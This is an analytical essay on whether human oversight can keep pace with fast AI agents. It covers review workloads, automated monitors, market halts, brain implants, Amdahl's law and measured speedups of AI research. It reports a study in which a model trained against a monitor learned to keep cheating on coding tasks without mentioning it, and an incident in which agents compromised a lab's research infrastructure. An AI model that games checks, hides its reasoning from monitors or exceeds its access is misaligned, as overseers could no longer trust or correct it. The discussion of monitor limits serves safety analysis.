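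If 100 agents each take two irreversible actions an hour, and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes ten people working full time. That may well be affordable. If each agent took 200 an hour, the reviews would take 1,000 people, and a company would have a strong reason to skip most of them. How well people keep up therefore depends less on how fast agents write than on how many irreversible actions they may take without asking.

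### Summaries and automated monitors

People can also use machines to shorten what they have to read, for example by turning a 10,000-word log into a one-page summary that takes two minutes to read. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared summaries of scientific papers by language models with summaries by people, and found that the odds of drawing too broad a conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. Newer models may do better, but readers still can't tell what a summary leaves out without going back to the original.

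An automated monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious cases to a person. Its value depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,490 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases, at three minutes each, takes about 25 hours instead of 500. But fewer than one flag in 50 is real, so reviewers may get used to dismissing them. One harmful action also goes through without anyone seeing it. It could be as minor as a typing error in a report, or as serious as deleting a company's records, which catching the other nine would not make up for.

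In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor one that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, but only 60% when it could see just the actions and their results. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. A monitor can therefore keep up with a fast machine and still fail, because the machine may learn to produce work that the monitor doesn't flag.

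Johnson and colleagues proposed another remedy for markets, adding traders whose strategies are the opposite of the most popular ones. In their model, this could reduce the sudden jumps to about a tenth of their size. It would work at machine speed, without anyone having to react. But someone would have to know which strategies were popular, and the proposal is based on a simplified model of a market.

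### Pauses

The five-second halt in E-mini trading is the best-known deliberate delay that seems to have worked. Prices stabilized as soon as trading resumed. The exchange triggers such halts automatically when standing orders could cause an excessive price move. During a halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new starting price.

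The five-second pause that interrupted the fall was too short for anyone to have understood the crash. It probably helped mainly by letting buy orders accumulate, so that the next sale didn't immediately use up the few that were left.

Many individual stocks and funds kept falling after 2:45, even as the E-mini recovered. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because those markets also differed in other ways, but it supports the case for a halt. The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, then worked with the exchanges to pause trading in single stocks whose prices moved too far. The first version of the rule stopped trading for five minutes, long enough for a person to look for news.

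According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also judged that the five-second halt had worked well on the day. But it warned that five seconds might be too short if big news caused the price move. People would then need time to work out what the news meant.

A halt works in a market because the exchange can stop all its traders at once, so none of them loses by waiting. A company can similarly hold its own agents' payments or deletions until someone approves them. Imposing a delay on rivals is much harder. A navy can't pause an incoming missile, and a trading firm that slows down alone may just lose money to firms that don't. Delays also don't help if nobody uses the extra time to check.

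### Could a brain implant widen the channel?

People might try to speed up their own connection to machines instead of slowing the machines down. Elon Musk said in 2018 that communicating through our fingers is "just too slow." He says the long-term purpose of Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded, is to create a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They argue that people could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and mistake this for having them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Meister told The Transmitter that neither the fingers nor the voice is much of a bottleneck. Results from blindfolded speedcubing support this view.

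So far, the rates people have reached with implants are below the prediction:

| Year | What the person did | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Imagined writing by hand | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 62 words per minute | about 5 |
| 2024 | Tried to speak, at the University of California, Davis | about 32 words per minute | about 3 |
| 2024 | Moved a cursor with Neuralink's implant | 8 bits per second | 8 |

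Zheng and Meister cite the first two results. The speech figures assume five characters per word and one bit per character, as for the typist, and ignore errors. In the 2023 study, the computer got about a quarter of the words wrong when it had to choose from a large vocabulary, so the true rate was lower. The Davis system was slower but got more than 97% of words right. Neuralink's figure comes from clicking on squares in a grid and treats every square as equally likely, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for English.

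These results fit the prediction but are a weak test of it, because the volunteers were paralysed and the implants recorded from a tiny fraction of the neurons involved. Poor recordings could explain the low rates just as well as slow thought could. A better test would be an implant that decoded speech almost perfectly in someone who could also talk and type. If that person could express far more with the implant than without it, Zheng and Meister would be wrong.

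Raw implant capacity can already be much higher. In 2025, Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep. The researchers played sounds to the sheep and decoded the sounds from activity in the auditory cortex. The result measured how well the device picked up signals, not how fast a sheep could decide or express anything.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle responds to Zheng and Meister on behalf of Paradromics, which has a stake in the question because it is developing high-data-rate implants. He largely accepts that human behaviour is limited to 10 to 50 bits per second, but argues that an implant must record far more than that to find the few bits that matter. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a licence plate.

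Angle's other argument is about experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but most of the fun would be gone. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe the world aloud to blind people. Angle agrees this is probably more useful than today's visual implants, but thinks people who have lost their sight want to see again.

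These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support Musk's case, because they concern control of one's own body and the quality of experience, not the speed of decisions. Angle even says that if only task performance counted, existing implants would already be fast enough to let us abandon our bodies.

Jiang makes the most careful case for diminishing returns. He distinguishes how many signals an implant can record, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much the person means to express. More electrodes improve the recording and often the decoding. But a decoder may also pick up a word the person considered and rejected, or was only reading silently. The person has to recognize and confirm a decoded word before it counts as communication, and that takes time. Good prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, as when a phone suggests the rest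 of a sentence, so Jiang expects real gains at first and much smaller ones later.

He leaves open whether the brain forms intentions much faster than the body can act on them, but he gives a reason to doubt it. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. This may be because mammals' muscles work at similar speeds and their brains evolved to match. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a rhythm's frequency doesn't measure how fast an animal thinks.

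A faster way to send out thoughts would only partly help people supervise machines, because the supervisor first has to take in what the machines have done. Jiang argues that nobody could upload a physical skill such as cycling, which the brain and body have to learn together, but he leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory. If an implant doubled a person's reading speed without loss of understanding, reading an hour of one agent's output would take six and a half hours instead of 13, and running a second agent would bring the total back to 13.

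## How much faster does work get when the thinking gets faster?

If an agent writes for one hour and a person then takes 13 hours to read the result, doubling the agent's speed saves half an hour out of 14. The end-to-end speedup (the job's original total time divided by its new total time) depends on the faster step's share of the original time, because the other steps still take as long as before.

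### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. The formula that bears his name works for faster thinking too:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the end-to-end speedup, p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, made up of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments, deliveries and approvals. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to less than one, but the 20 days remain:

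1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8

At 10,000 times human speed, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares calculate, the thinking would take about 12 minutes and the project would still take 20 days. The end-to-end speedup for other projects looks like this:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
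| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, the overall speedup S from faster thinking can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster can finish a project 1,000 times faster only if everything besides thinking originally took less than a thousandth of the total time.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow ones stay as slow as before. People who expect very large speedups mostly dispute the second assumption.

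### Timing whole tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol offers a good test of the formula, because customers can run the same model at two speeds. OpenAI puts Ultrafast mode at up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras, which makes the hardware for that mode, ran Sol both ways on GDPval, a test of professional knowledge work. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times sooner, with no loss of quality. Rearranging Amdahl's formula gives the share of the original time that went into producing tokens:

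p = (1 − 1/5.6) ÷ (1 − 1/14) = 0.88

The other 12% presumably went to things like running programs and opening files. On these figures, a task that used to take an hour included 53 minutes of writing and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts the writing to under 4 minutes, so the task takes about 11. Even if Sol wrote instantly, the task would get done only 8.7 times faster.

The 14 is a maximum, so p is uncertain. If Sol typically wrote ten times faster during the test, p would be 91% and the ceiling would be 11.5. The timing also covers only the model's work. If a person spends 10 minutes explaining the task and 20 minutes checking the result, an hour of model work becomes a 90-minute job at standard speed and a 41-minute job with Ultrafast, a speedup of 2.2.

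Tasks that involve many tools speed up less. As Harris describes it, a coding agent alternates between writing and using tools, and faster generation shortens only the time spent writing. If each round takes 30 seconds of writing and 60 seconds of running a test, writing eight times faster cuts the round from 90 seconds to about 64.

Cerebras also timed Sol Ultrafast against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol finished seven times faster, although by Cerebras's comparison it writes 11 times faster. The two ratios aren't enough to calculate p, because the models differ, run in different software and may write different numbers of tokens per question.

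Running copies of Fable 5 in parallel would also shorten the exam. Its questions don't depend on one another, so each copy could answer a different one, and the exam would take only as long as the slowest copy took.

### More thinkers instead of faster ones

Amdahl's formula also applies to extra copies, if s is the number of copies and p is the share of the work they can divide among themselves. Faster thinking speeds up all of the thinking, while extra copies help only with work that can be divided.

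Mathematics can split surprisingly well. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions that carry a million-dollar prize. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours:

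10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

One agent would have to work nonstop for 100 years to put in that many hours. It might have needed fewer, because many of the 10,000 agents presumably duplicated one another's work or followed ideas that failed. But no chain of reasoning could have lasted longer than 88 hours, even if the agents passed results to one another. At GPT-6 Astra's standard speed of 54 tokens a second, a chain that long would contain at most 17 million tokens.

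The 88 hours may also leave out some of the thinking. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Large numbers of agents suit a problem like this because they can try many approaches at once. Failed attempts do little harm because a computer can check a formal proof. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on any given day, a single agent would need about 1,000 days on average. With 1,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds on the first day is 63%. With 10,000 it is 99.995%, so adding more agents would make almost no difference. Copies of one model tend to share ideas and blind spots, so in practice their chances aren't independent and the gain is smaller.

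Other problems can barely be split among agents. A weather simulation has to finish one time step before it can start the next, and the steps of a training run also have to happen in order. No number of agents can find out this year whether a new treatment keeps patients alive for five years. Enrolling more patients would make the answer more precise but wouldn't make it arrive sooner.

A series of experiments in which each result determines the next one falls in between. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and the company expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day. If an agent's overnight run takes ten hours, a speedup of 5.6 reduces it to 1.8. Four rounds then fit into eight hours, with some time left to read the results. Running four agents in parallel overnight at the old speed couldn't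 replace those rounds, because each round needs the results of the previous one. If a long training run takes up most of the night, rather than the agent's own work, a faster agent would barely help.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies have a strong reason to use their own models for research, and much of that research happens on computers. Large speedups should therefore appear in AI research earlier than in most fields.

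In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October, the average had reached 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, a researcher with 5.7 agent-days to draw on would get 6.7 times as much done. OpenAI's staff value the agents far less than that. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the strongest agents. A team that does the same work with 60% of its people is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive per person. This is only an opinion about a hypothetical trade, but it suggests that a team's output grows much less than the amount of thinking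 available to it.

One reason is that agents still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated during those months, so better choices of task may explain some of the improvement.

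A simple calculation gives an idea of what these rates are worth. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends half an hour explaining and checking each one, and redoes the failures personally. The average time per task is:

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

This is a speedup of 1.4. At March's success rate, the average would be 2.8 hours and the speedup only 1.07. Success also varies greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a bottleneck, since it limits how many experiments can run, however quickly someone thinks of them.

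The most detailed outside estimate concerns Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks since October 2025 with the rate over the previous 19 months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

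| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Rate when the data include other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7. That is close to the figure implied by OpenAI's survey, though the two measure different things. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to separate AI's contribution from other changes. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so progress on them may not carry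 over to messier work.

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by the time the work would take people. If that part had taken no time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people still led, or its share must have grown considerably by October. In August, Anthropic itself described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

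In a smaller study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of human work, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, and it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

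By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) adds that AI was behind 91.3% of code changes by September, but people still had to steer or contribute to 88.1% of the changes that engineers merged. AI can write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up the company's research much. If writing code takes 30% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.4 times faster.

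A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains partly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He linked it to both better performance and more frequent releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both accounts could be accurate. AI may do much of the work on each model without making models improve faster than before, and its contribution may have grown since September. The October finding is the stronger evidence for the period it covers because it compares measurements over time.

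### What forecasters expect

Agents now work several times as many hours as OpenAI's researchers, while the best estimates of the speedup in progress are around twofold or less. Slow steps evidently matter a great deal now, and forecasters disagree about whether that will continue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects large speedups. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of a very capable model, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and predicted that they could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That speedup is only about tenfold because he expected experiments, missing data, physical laws and human institutions to slow the models down. But a tenfold speedup from thinking 100 times faster still requires p to be 91%. Biologists and doctors surely spend more than 9% of their projects on experiments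 and trials, so the forecast depends on those steps getting shorter too.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, goes much further but also includes bottlenecks. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster. The copies make progress in AI methods only four times faster. By September, a better model thinks 50 times faster than people and progress is about 50 times faster, limited mainly by computing power for experiments.

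METR's assessment persuaded some forecasters that such a scenario could arrive early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the actual pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but says bottlenecks may still appear. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in that time.

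Compounding means that better models help to build the next ones sooner. Suppose the first generation takes nine months of research, and each new model halves the research time for the next. The total is 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + …, which never exceeds 18 months, so any number of generations would fit into a year and a half. But if every generation also needs a three-month training run, the result is very different:

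| Generation | Research (months) | Training (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.0 |

Progress still speeds up fourfold, but then it levels off. Huxiu makes this argument and adds that chips and data centres take years to order and build. It also says progress is likely to slow after a fast start, because once researchers have found the easy improvements, each further gain takes far more experiments and computing power. The table instead assumes that research time keeps halving. Which assumption is closer to the truth matters at least as much as how long a training run takes.

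Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Almost all survey respondents (98%) expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But Liao and colleagues caution that faster work on some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. For example, if a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test, discovering it 100 times faster makes the whole process only about 1.6 times faster.

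### Can fast thinkers shorten the slow steps?

The main reply to these calculations is that p isn't fixed. A very fast thinker facing a 20-day wait would look for ways to avoid it. It could simulate an experiment, design one experiment to answer questions that would otherwise take five, or choose an approach that needs no experiment. Amodei argued in 2024 that bottlenecks would limit intelligence at first, but that it would increasingly find ways around them. In his view, clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes large, careful studies. A drug with a strong effect could show it sooner and in fewer patients.

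Modest examples already exist. OpenAI's researchers used to wait for help from other teams when their experiments broke. AI agents now solve many of these problems, attendance at the teams' help sessions has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. METR's pilot involved the same kind of redesign, since participants used AI to reduce the time a computer takes to train a model.

Once thinking is fast, reducing the waiting can shorten a project more than speeding up the thinking further. In the 100-day project, with thinking already 100 times faster, halving the 20 days of waiting raises the end-to-end speedup from 4.8 to 9.3 times. Finishing the whole project 100 times sooner would require cutting those 20 days to about five hours. For the whole project to speed up as much as the thinking does, every other slow step has to speed up by the same factor, and a single step that stays slow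 will limit the overall speedup.

Some steps are still hard to speed up. Cells need time to divide, and a simulation can replace an experiment only where people already know enough to trust it. Redesigning a slow step may also take slow experiments. More output also means more checking. According to The Rundown AI, a sign error led OpenAI in October 2026 to withdraw three of the mathematical manuscripts it had released the day before, and it revised 14 others. Mathematicians can catch such errors with computer-checked proofs, but no equivalent exists for deciding whether a research direction is promising or a drug is safe.

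People can also add slow steps on purpose. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But people can work around such delays. When OpenAI later placed extra restrictions on Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

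Huxiu reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a longer delay, urging the US Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. Adding a 90-day wait to the three-month training run in the table would make each generation take at least six months, however fast the models became.
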